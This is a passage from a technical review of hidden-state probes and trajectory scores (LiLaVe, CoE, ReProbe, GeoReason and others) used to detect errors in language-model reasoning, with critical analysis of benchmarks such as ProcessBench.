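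Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop reasoning early on MATH problems, as soon as its predicted probability passed a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%, while 0.9 saved 19% without lowering accuracy. At similar token use, stopping after a fixed number of chunks gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe.

Some of the signal appears before the model has written the intermediate answer. In one experiment, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and 79% at its best. These figures are hard to interpret because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so always predicting "right" would be nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. The rise suggests that the hidden states become more informative towards the end of a chunk.

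Zhang and colleagues also found that a probe worked much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. But the weaker result may partly come from having fewer labels, since the chat model provided only one example per problem, at most 1,000 in total, compared with 6,259 from the reasoning model.

### LiLaVe: more tokens and more layers

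Another probe, LiLaVe, got good results from a similar model without long reasoning traces. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) tests it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. LiLaVe takes the hidden states of the last 16 tokens at five layers, which gives 80 vectors per answer. A classifier predicts from each vector whether the final answer is right, and LiLaVe averages the 80 predictions.

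The classifier consists of decision trees, which sort a vector by comparing some of its components with set thresholds. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each set of questions, using five answers to each of 1,000 questions.

LiLaVe had an AUROC of 86% on GSM8K, 88% on MATH-500 and 93% on simple linear equations. Piotrowski and colleagues compared it with two language-model verifiers, each trained on more than 250,000 examples. LiLaVe beat one of them on four of five datasets and the other on two. It also scored higher than token probabilities on all five.

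Sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its tokens, affects these figures. In a test on GSM8K, classifiers trained on answers sampled at a temperature of 1.1 had an AUROC of 91% on answers sampled at that temperature but 79% on greedy answers. High temperatures probably produce more errors that are easy to spot. CoE's results come from greedy answers, so a direct comparison could overstate LiLaVe's advantage.

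Question difficulty also contributes. On MATH, a classifier that used only the first few tokens did clearly better than chance. At that point the model has worked out hardly any of the solution, so the classifier is probably distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. This may help explain why LiLaVe did less well at choosing among answers. With many samples per question, taking the answer with the highest score was less accurate than ordinary majority voting. Weighting the votes by the score did better, with the largest gain on MATH.

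In another experiment, Llama processed answers from a different model, Phi-3.5-mini. A classifier trained on Llama's own answers then scored the Phi-3.5-mini answers using Llama's hidden states.

| Questions | Phi's hidden states | Llama's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83% | 83% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 79% | 83% |
| GSM-Symbolic, harder version | 78% | 76% |
| Linear equations | 96% | 94% |
| MATH-500 | 93% | 91% |

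The results are nearly the same, so any capable model that reads the text can detect much of what LiLaVe detects. A high AUROC is therefore not evidence that a probe has found information about how the answer was produced that is available only from the generating model's hidden states. For the same reason, an open model could check answers from a closed one.

### Transfer to new questions

A probe may learn features of its training questions that don't apply elsewhere. The table shows AUROCs for both probes on familiar and new sets of questions.

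| Probe | Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate answers | GSM8K | 82% | 80% | AIME 69%, KnowLogic 56% |
| Intermediate answers | MATH | 83% | 84% | AIME 76%, KnowLogic 63% |
| Intermediate answers | KnowLogic | 77% | 74% | AIME 81%, KnowLogic 67% |
| LiLaVe | GSM8K | 86% | 84% | linear equations 87% |
| LiLaVe | MATH | 72% | 88% | linear equations 53% |
| LiLaVe | Linear equations | 75% | 71% | linear equations 93% |

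Transfer within mathematics is often good but not reliable. LiLaVe loses only four points on MATH when trained on labels from GSM8K, but it is close to chance on linear equations when trained on MATH. The probe trained on logic puzzles ranks mathematics answers better than answers to the puzzles, which shows that performance depends on the test questions as well as the training data.

Calibration transfers less well than ranking. The intermediate-answer probes trained on other questions had calibration errors of 0.25 to 0.31 on AIME. A threshold chosen on easy problems would therefore let through a very different share of errors on hard ones.

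One argument Wang and colleagues make for CoE is that methods that learn from labels transfer poorly. They compared CoE with ITI, which uses labels from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and with MIND, which learned from false statements based on Wikipedia. The AUROCs are for Llama3-8B.

| Questions | ITI | MIND | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 83.48% | 74.52% | 72.21% | 74.74% |
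| GSM8K | 47.49% | 51.28% | 69.84% | 71.20% |
| MATH | 46.02% | 50.67% | 75.23% | 74.95% |
| TheoremQA | 48.35% | 43.96% | 67.94% | 60.47% |

ITI scores highest where it has relevant labels but performs at chance on mathematics. In this comparison, the two detectors of factual errors do not transfer to calculations and proofs. There is little reason to expect them to, because an arithmetic slip is a different kind of mistake from believing a myth. ITI's lead on TruthfulQA may also overstate its ability, because Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it had been fitted to that dataset.

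A probe trained on mathematics would probably have beaten CoE in the table, since LiLaVe and the intermediate-answer probe both exceed 80% on GSM8K and MATH with related models. Even when trained on logic puzzles, the intermediate-answer probe reached 77% on GSM8K, although it judged answers from a different model. CoE's advantage is that it can be used on a new kind of question without any relevant labels.

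### Does movement add anything to position?

LiLaVe and the intermediate-answer probe use the hidden states, whereas CoE uses the movement between them. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches. Its models read a question followed by a proposed answer, usually a short one, and wrote no reasoning. The task was to judge whether the answer was right.

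Damirchi and colleagues first tried simple measures of movement across layers. Velocity is the distance between one layer's state and the next, and acceleration is the change in that distance. Unlike the κ term in CoT-Kinetics, this acceleration does not measure changes in direction. In the earlier example with states at 0, 1, 0 and 1 on a line, the velocity is always 1, so the acceleration is zero despite the two reversals. They also tried two kinds of curvature and the total path length.

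One study used the correct labels to look for rules that separated right from wrong answers, which should have favoured the movement scores it tested. Velocity did best, but no score consistently matched the accuracy of choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Averaging the hidden states over tokens first, as CoE does, lowered performance. These results are a reason for caution about using movement scores in general, though the study didn't test CoE on the long solutions for which it works best.

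Damirchi and colleagues then trained a classifier. For each token, they computed the displacement from each layer's hidden state to the next layer's, which keeps both the direction and the size of the movement. They fed these displacements in order to an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and retains information from earlier items. The LSTM has 4.76 million parameters, which must be trained on labelled answers.

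They also trained the same LSTM on the hidden states themselves, to separate the effect of movement from that of the classifier, and tried a network that used the displacements but ignored their order. The linear probe in the table uses one token at the middle layer. Each figure is the average accuracy on eight sets of questions not used for training.

| Trained on | Linear probe | Displacements, order ignored | LSTM on displacements | LSTM on hidden states |
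|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.49% | 73.17% | 79.31% | 83.62% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.00% | 72.75% | 76.34% | 76.55% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.11% | 72.70% | 76.83% | 69.85% |

The hidden states did better than the displacements for two of the three training sets, and the two averages over all three sets are within a point. Most of the improvement over the linear probe therefore comes from using a stronger classifier and giving it many more vectors, in sequence. Damirchi and colleagues argue that displacements remove misleading information about the wording, and the OpenBookQA result supports this for one dataset.

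Displacements can't contain information that the hidden states lack, because each one is the difference between two states:

$$d^l = h^{l+1}-h^l, \qquad h^l = h^0 + d^0 + d^1 + \dots + d^{l-1}.$$

The starting vector and all the displacements are enough to recover every state, so movement may make a pattern easier to learn, but it is not a separate source of evidence. CoE discards much of this information because it reduces each movement to a distance and an angle. Two answers whose states move equally far in different directions can get the same score, while a trained classifier can learn that one of those directions is associated with wrong answers.

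The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, was 96.91% accurate on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, while the LSTM trained on BoolQ itself was only 85.05% accurate. This result needs checking. Without BoolQ, the ARC-Challenge LSTM's lead over the linear probe shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2.

### How many labels a probe needs

The methods need different numbers of labels, and more labels do not always mean a more complex classifier.

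| Method | What the labels determine | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| CLUE | two averages | 20,000 traces per model |
| Intermediate-answer probe | a linear or small two-layer classifier | up to 1,000 problems, with several thousand intermediate answers |
| LiLaVe | a set of decision trees | 5,000 answers to 1,000 questions |
| LSTM on displacements | 4.76 million parameters | the training set of one benchmark |

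None of the papers on these methods shows how many labels a probe needs to outperform CoE. CLUE's tests include neither CoE nor a trained probe, and LiLaVe's tests do not include CoE. Noël's test on formal proofs is the closest to a matched comparison. In that test, the best probe beat HFER by about six points.

A rough calculation gives a sense of the possible range. Suppose that the hidden states of right and wrong answers form two round clouds that differ only in their centres, and that a perfect classifier would have an AUROC of 88%. The centres are then Δ = 1.66 standard deviations apart. A classifier that estimates them from n right and n wrong answers, as CLUE does, achieves an effective separation of about

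$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 2D/n}},$$

where D is the number of independent directions in which the states vary. More directions mean more noise in the averages. To match a label-free score with an AUROC of 70%, the classifier needs an n of about 0.18 × D. That is 18 answers of each kind if the states vary in 100 directions, but about 740 if they vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions of a typical 8-billion-parameter model.

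The lower end is more plausible because real hidden states usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Zhang and colleagues also found in a pilot test that limiting the training data to 1,000 problems did not make their probe perform worse. If the lower end is right, the hundred or so marked answers needed to check CoE's sign would also be enough to train a competitive probe.

The number of answers to be marked also depends on how often the model is correct. Gemma 2 2B solved only about 5% of the MATH problems, and LiLaVe's AUROC on them was 53%, which Piotrowski and colleagues attribute to the lack of correct answers in the training data. At that success rate, someone would have to mark about 360 answers to find 18 correct ones.

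A direct test would be to train probes on 25, 50, 100, 200 and more marked answers from one model and compare them with CoE and token count on the same new questions. Each size should be tested with several random samples, because a probe trained on 25 answers could do well or badly by luck. Giving a probe the CoE score as an extra input would also show whether CoE adds anything useful to what the probe learns from the hidden states.

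## Scoring single reasoning steps

The formulas for CoE and CoT-Kinetics can score a single step if the average covers only that step's tokens, but there is little evidence that these step scores can detect mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues tested CoT-Kinetics on labelled steps, it did about as well as plain entropy. Trained verifiers do better, but training them requires labelled steps.

### From a whole answer to one step

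Turning CoE into a step score involves four operations:

1. Split the trace into steps.
2. At each layer, average the hidden states over the tokens of one step.
3. Follow this average from layer to layer and compute CoE-R or CoE-C.
4. Compare the value with a threshold or with the values of other steps.

Only the averaging differs from the whole-answer version. Because of attention, the step's hidden states still reflect the question and the earlier steps.

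Paragraph breaks are the usual step boundaries, but models use them inconsistently. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some solutions consisted of many short fragments and others of a few long paragraphs. They removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones between logically complete steps. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) instructed chat models to write each step on its own line, but treated every sentence as a step when a reasoning model was thinking freely. Moving a boundary changes the averages for the steps on both sides, so the same text can get different scores under different rules.

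Flagging the lowest-scoring step in each trace requires no threshold, but it flags a step even when the solution is correct throughout. Comparing each step's score with a threshold makes it possible to find no error in a trace, but choosing the threshold normally requires labelled steps.

Other methods track how hidden states change from one step to the next, much as *Tracing the Traces* does with blocks of 500 tokens. *CoRE* (2025) represents each step by the last layer's hidden state at the step's final token. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) averages the hidden states of all the step's tokens at one layer.

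### Why steps are harder to score than answers

A step might have 40 tokens and a trace 4,000. If the tokens varied independently, the random error in the step's average would be ten times as large as in the trace's average.

Differences in length also matter more for single steps. In the earlier example, where each token moved mostly in its own direction, the average would move by about 2.4 units for a 20-token step and 1.5 units for an 80-token step. The average would move 63% further for the shorter step, so CoE could partly rank steps by length.

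Steps also differ in purpose: one may introduce a variable, while others multiply two numbers or restate the question. Formulas and prose use different tokens, so their hidden-state trajectories probably differ whether or not the steps are correct. If most mistakes occur in calculations, a score that merely distinguishes formulas from prose will have an AUROC above 50% for detecting mistakes. Comparing several versions of the same step, written after the same text, would largely avoid this problem.

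A false alarm also becomes more likely as a solution gets longer. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a flawless nine-step solution has a 63% chance of passing. Passing 90% of such solutions would require a false-alarm rate of about 1.2% per step.

### What counts as a wrong step

A reasoning step can follow correctly from the steps before it even if the solution is flawed, and a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. Suppose a model has to calculate 12 × 15 + 20, which is 200.

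| Step | Valid given the earlier steps? | No error so far? | Final answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 170 | no | no | yes |
| 170 + 20 = 190 | yes | no | yes |
| Checking: 12 × 15 is 180, so the total is 200 | yes | no | yes |

A verifier trained to answer one of these questions can score poorly when tested on another. Zheng and colleagues label only the first wrong step, so they don't have to judge the steps after it. Alvarez and Baheri count every step after the first error as wrong, including the correction in the last row. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that use tools, compares step evaluations that carry earlier errors forward with ones that judge each step independently.

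A process reward model is a language model trained to grade individual steps. Some of these models learn from labels that estimate how often a step leads to the right final answer. A wrong step such as "12 × 15 = 170" can therefore get a good label if the model solving the problem usually corrects the error later. Showing the grader the correct answer can cause a related problem. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that graders shown the answer accepted flawed steps in solutions with right answers and rejected sound steps in solutions with wrong ones.

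A method can use hidden states from individual steps without being able to judge whether each step is correct. *HSRM* (2026) trains a verifier on the hidden states at step boundaries, but tests whether the verifier picks solutions with the right final answer. Good results on that test would not show that the verifier can locate a mistake.

### ProcessBench

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step or recorded that there was none. Three people examined each solution, and up to two more joined if those three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators gave the same verdict, which excluded about 30%, so the remaining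 mistakes are probably clearer than average.

The main measure is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_{\text{correct}}\,A_{\text{error}}}{A_{\text{correct}}+A_{\text{error}}}.$$

$A_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of flawless solutions in which the verifier flags nothing. $A_{\text{error}}$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier's first flag is on the first wrong step, so a flag one step late counts as a miss. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so a verifier that never flags anything scores 0%. A verifier that passes 90% of flawless solutions and locates the first error in 20% of flawed ones scores 33%, far below the arithmetic mean of 55%.

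Guessing without reading the solutions can score higher than that. Suppose a quarter of all first errors occur in the second step. A program that marks a random third of the solutions as correct and marks the second step as the first error in the rest would have an accuracy of 1/3 on correct solutions and 1/6 on incorrect ones, for an F1 of 22%. Mistakes in ProcessBench cluster in the early steps, so a verifier's F1 near 20% may reflect little more than where errors usually occur.

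In the original tests, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on human labels reached 56.5%, and OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to check the solutions, reached 87.9%. A year later, *ScalePRM* reported 67.5% for a 14-billion-parameter reward model trained without reference answers. A reward model trained on pseudo-labels did very badly in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this test.

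ProcessBench also shows how often right answers follow from flawed reasoning. Annotators found a mistake in the following shares of solutions with right final answers:

| Problems | Right answers | Share with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% |

Bi and colleagues hypothesize that traces with high CoT-Kinetics energy are sounder. This has not been tested, but these labels would make a test possible. Of ProcessBench's 1,700 solutions with right answers, 1,179 are sound and 521 contain an error. The models that wrote them all have public weights, so researchers could recompute the hidden states and compare the energies of the two groups. Each comparison should use solutions from one model to one set of problems, because flawed solutions are much more common on hard problems. One limitation is that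 chat models, not reasoning models, wrote the solutions.

### Movement scores on labelled steps

CoE, CoT-Kinetics and StALT seem to have no published results on ProcessBench or PRM800K, although an appendix could contain some. PRM800K is an older collection with about 800,000 human labels for the steps in 75,000 solutions, according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025). The test by Zhao and colleagues used other datasets.

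The closest work on these two collections is GeoReason, the method of Alvarez and Baheri. It projects each step's averaged hidden state onto a small number of directions, giving a vector $z_t$ for step t, and measures

$$v_t = \|z_t-z_{t-1}\|, \qquad a_t = \|z_t-2z_{t-1}+z_{t-2}\|.$$

The first measures the distance from the previous step. The second measures the change between two successive displacements, as κ does in CoT-Kinetics, but across steps instead of layers. Alvarez and Baheri expect the first reasoning error to appear as an abrupt departure from the usual movement, whereas CoT-Kinetics treats large movements across layers as a good sign.

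GeoReason has two versions, a "teacher" and a "student". The teacher cannot be used in practice because it needs labels for which steps of the trace are correct before it can score them. It averages the hidden states of the correct steps and measures every other state relative to that average. Alvarez and Baheri describe its results as an upper bound on the signal in the hidden states, but the procedure can separate correct from incorrect steps even if there is no signal.

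Suppose a trace has four correct steps and one wrong one, and their hidden states are pure noise. Each correct step pulls the average of the correct steps towards itself, so its expected squared distance from that average is 0.75 times the noise variance, compared with 1.25 times for the wrong step. Over thousands of dimensions, this difference would identify the wrong step almost every time. Projecting the states onto fewer directions makes the separation less reliable but doesn't remove the bias.

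The student is a neural network that takes the raw hidden states and learns from step labels and the teacher's outputs. It needs no labels for a new trace. It outperformed baselines that used entropy, probes or attention on data like its training data, but its performance collapsed on new models and datasets. Because it is trained and uses the full vectors, its results do not show whether distances alone can find mistakes.

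According to their theory, no method based only on the geometry of a model's hidden states can be guaranteed to find a mistake if the states look just like those of correct reasoning.

### ReProbe and its label-free baselines

ReProbe is a trained network with fewer than 10 million parameters that estimates whether each reasoning step is correct. It takes the hidden states of every token in the step from all layers, processes them with a small transformer, and averages the results over the step. A classifier then turns this average into a probability. The model that writes the solution stays unchanged. Another version of ReProbe uses attention weights and output scores instead of hidden states.

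Ni and colleagues trained it on about 32,000 solutions to 10,800 problems from PRM800K. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 labelled the steps in one version, and the model that wrote the solutions labelled its own steps in the other. Both labelling models saw the correct final answer, so the bias that *ScalePRM* describes could affect the labels. DeepSeek-R1 also supplied the labels for the main test. Its judgements agreed with human ones on 95% of the PRM800K steps that Ni and colleagues checked and on about 90% of steps elsewhere.

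The table shows how well several methods detected wrong steps by Qwen3-8B. The measure is AUPR, with wrong steps as the target.

| Method | Mathematics | Planning and general questions | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.9% | 36.8% | 27.8% |
| Entropy | 17.3% | 39.0% | 30.9% |
| Maximum probability | 17.4% | 41.8% | 32.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 18.2% | 40.9% | 32.4% |
| Best 7-billion-parameter reward model | 51.4% | 59.5% | 56.5% |
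| ReProbe, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8% | 63.9% | 58.2% |
| ReProbe, labels from Qwen3-8B itself | 49.8% | 66.7% | 60.4% |

Semantic entropy samples several alternatives and measures how much their meanings differ. Semantic entropy and maximum probability were the best of nine label-free baselines, but all nine were only slightly better than chance. None of them uses the movement of hidden states. ReProbe nearly matched the best reward model on mathematics, which both were trained on, and did better on other subjects.

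The results for reasoning models are less consistent. Across all eight datasets, ReProbe scored higher than the best reward model on Qwen3-1.7B (44.7% vs. 42.7%) but lower on Qwen3-32B (58.5% vs. 61.3%). Most of the gap on Qwen3-32B comes from GSM8K, where ReProbe scored 53.5% and the reward model 93.0%.

Pooling steps from different problems can confound step quality with problem difficulty, as pooling whole answers does, because hard problems contain more wrong steps. Ni and colleagues also used ReProbe in beam search, which avoids this by comparing steps for the same problem. The system keeps five partial solutions, generates five possible next steps for each, and keeps the best five of the 25 results. Averaged over seven datasets, beam search reached 76.6% accuracy using ReProbe with hidden states and DeepSeek-R1's training labels, compared with 71.6% and 70.7% using the two reward models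 they tested. This is good evidence that ReProbe can rank alternative steps for the same problem.

ReProbe was less successful at choosing one of ten complete answers from Qwen3-1.7B. Its average accuracy was 60.6%, compared with 52.8% for a single attempt, but maximum probability also reached 60.6% without any training. ReProbe did better than maximum probability on mathematics (68.4% against 64.2%) and worse on general questions (48.9% against 55.3%).

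The cost of the labels is unclear. Ni and colleagues put the total annotation cost at $200 when describing the training, but when discussing limitations they say DeepSeek-R1's labels cost more than $2,000.

### Four step verifiers and attention-graph curvature

Kim and colleagues tested ReProbe and three other trained verifiers on ProcessBench in October 2026. They used 1,994 solutions from seven models with at most 8 billion parameters each. Of the three other verifiers, one is a logistic classifier that uses Noël's five statistics at every layer, and another is a logistic classifier that uses the last hidden state of a step. The third adapts the intermediate-answer probe of Zhang and colleagues to reasoning steps.

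They then gave each verifier extra information about attention. In an attention graph, a link runs from each token to every earlier token it attends to. Kim and colleagues convert the attention a on a link into a weight w = −ln a, so weak attention gives a large weight. The directed Forman curvature of a link e is

$$F(e) = 2-\sqrt{w_e}\left(\sum_{\text{in}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{w}}+\sum_{\text{out}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{w}}\right).$$

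The first sum covers the links that enter the token where e starts, and the second covers the links that leave the token where e ends. Suppose there is one link of each kind, and both links and e have an attention of 0.5. The curvature is then 0. If the attention on e falls to 0.1, the curvature falls to −1.65. A low value can therefore indicate a weak connection between two strong ones. Kim and colleagues thought this might help to distinguish faulty steps. They summarise the curvatures at each layer by their minimum, maximum, median and quartiles.

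| Verifier | F1, original input | F1, with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Noël's statistics, logistic classifier | 32.6% | 34.7% |
| Last hidden state, logistic classifier | 18.3% | 19.1% |
| Probe adapted from Zhang and colleagues | 29.9% | 30.4% |
| ReProbe | 29.3% | 34.7% |

Curvature improved all four averages, but the gain for the adapted probe was not statistically significant. For ReProbe, adding simpler summaries of the attention weights gave only 30.7% and 31.0%, so curvature seems to add information they lack. Computing curvature made the model's forward pass about 18% slower.

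The classifier on the last hidden state is no better than the blind guess in the example above. The others probably do better than a blind guess, but their comparison has no blind baseline, and some of the inputs may reveal how far into the solution a step is. Noël's statistics and the curvatures both come from a graph of all the text up to the end of the step, which grows as the solution continues. If all the weights in the curvature formula are equal, the curvature is 2 minus the number of neighbouring links, so it can depend heavily on text length. Giving each verifier the step number and the number of preceding tokens would show how much of the gain comes from position.

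The low scores do not show that hidden states contain little information about mistakes. Kim and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each combination of model and problem set, using about 60% of the 22 to 164 solutions in each. The original ReProbe learned from about 32,000 solutions and used every layer, while their version used only the last. Kim and colleagues also caution that their figures are not comparable with published ProcessBench scores, which pool solutions from different models.

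### CoE as a gate for ten-token drafts

*Look Before You Leap* (Kingetsu, Yokoo et al., 2026) applies CoE to pieces of text shorter than most steps. The method builds on speculative decoding, in which a fast procedure drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Here the same model does both. It drafts four possible continuations of ten tokens each, and a gate determines how much to keep.

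For each continuation, the gate averages the hidden states over the first token, then the first two, and so on up to all ten. It computes CoE-C for each prefix, using the version that divides distances by the endpoint distance. It combines each value with those of the shorter prefixes, giving more weight to longer prefixes. The gate accepts the longest prefix whose combined score reaches a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.40, the first four combined scores are 0.30, 0.42, 0.38 and 0.45, and the rest are below 0.40, the gate accepts four tokens even though the three-token prefix would fail. If no prefix passes in any continuation, a fallback rule chooses the next text.

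Averaging over tokens was essential. In pilot tests without averaging, a few numerals, symbols and rare word pieces dominated the score, and the gate rejected every draft.

Kingetsu and colleagues set the threshold by computing scores on 50 unlabelled prompts and choosing the value that a target share of the scores exceed. This controls how much text the gate accepts, but not how much of that text is correct. A threshold set on MATH-500 let through 23.2% of drafts on GSM8K and 97.5% on GPQA, although the model was far less accurate on GPQA. On MATH-500 itself, only 33.8% passed, although the standard target was 80%. Kingetsu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but this test may have used another target or counted acceptance differently.

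The table compares Qwen3-8B's accuracy in thinking mode with and without the gate. The first three sets have 100 questions each, and the AIME sets have 30 each.

| Questions | Single answer | Majority vote of four | CoE picks one of four | CoE gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.7% | 97.2% | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| MATH-500 | 90.9% | 91.5% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| GPQA | 57.0% | 58.3% | 55.3% | 61.0% |
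| AIME 2024 | 75.8% | 80.3% | 71.6% | 77.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.3% | 72.8% | 60.0% | 70.7% |

The gate did better than a single answer on all five sets, but its lead over majority voting on the first three was less than three percentage points. On the MATH-500 questions, replacing CoE with token probabilities or entropy lowered accuracy only slightly, from 92.0% to 90.7% and 90.0% respectively. The gains were larger for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which went from 74.4% to 85.5% on GSM8K. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, majority voting did much better than the gate, at 83.3% against 70.6%.

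The fourth column shows directly how well CoE chooses among several attempts at the same question, which the main CoE tests did not settle. Across three models and five question sets, the answer with the highest CoE score was right less often than a single attempt in 11 of 15 cases. The gate may still work because short drafts differ from whole answers, but its gains might also come from generating four continuations and repeatedly cutting them short.

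Kingetsu and colleagues report that the gate was 2.6 to 7.9 times as fast as majority voting. They do not report the time for a single ordinary answer, which would be a more demanding comparison. With the MATH-500 threshold, the gate kept an average of 2.66 tokens from each accepted draft on GSM8K. Writing a ten-token draft takes ten successive passes, in which ordinary decoding would produce ten tokens of the answer, so the gate is probably slower than writing a single answer on such problems. The timings are also inconsistent, with 328 seconds per MATH-500 problem in the main results and 183 seconds in the comparison of scores.

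Kingetsu and colleagues found only a weak relationship between acceptance and correctness, with largely overlapping acceptance rates for right and wrong answers on GPQA and AIME. They acknowledge that the gate cannot reliably detect subtle errors. They also ran a version that always kept the lowest-scoring candidate, but reported only its speed. If it were as accurate as the normal gate, the improvement would have little to do with CoE.
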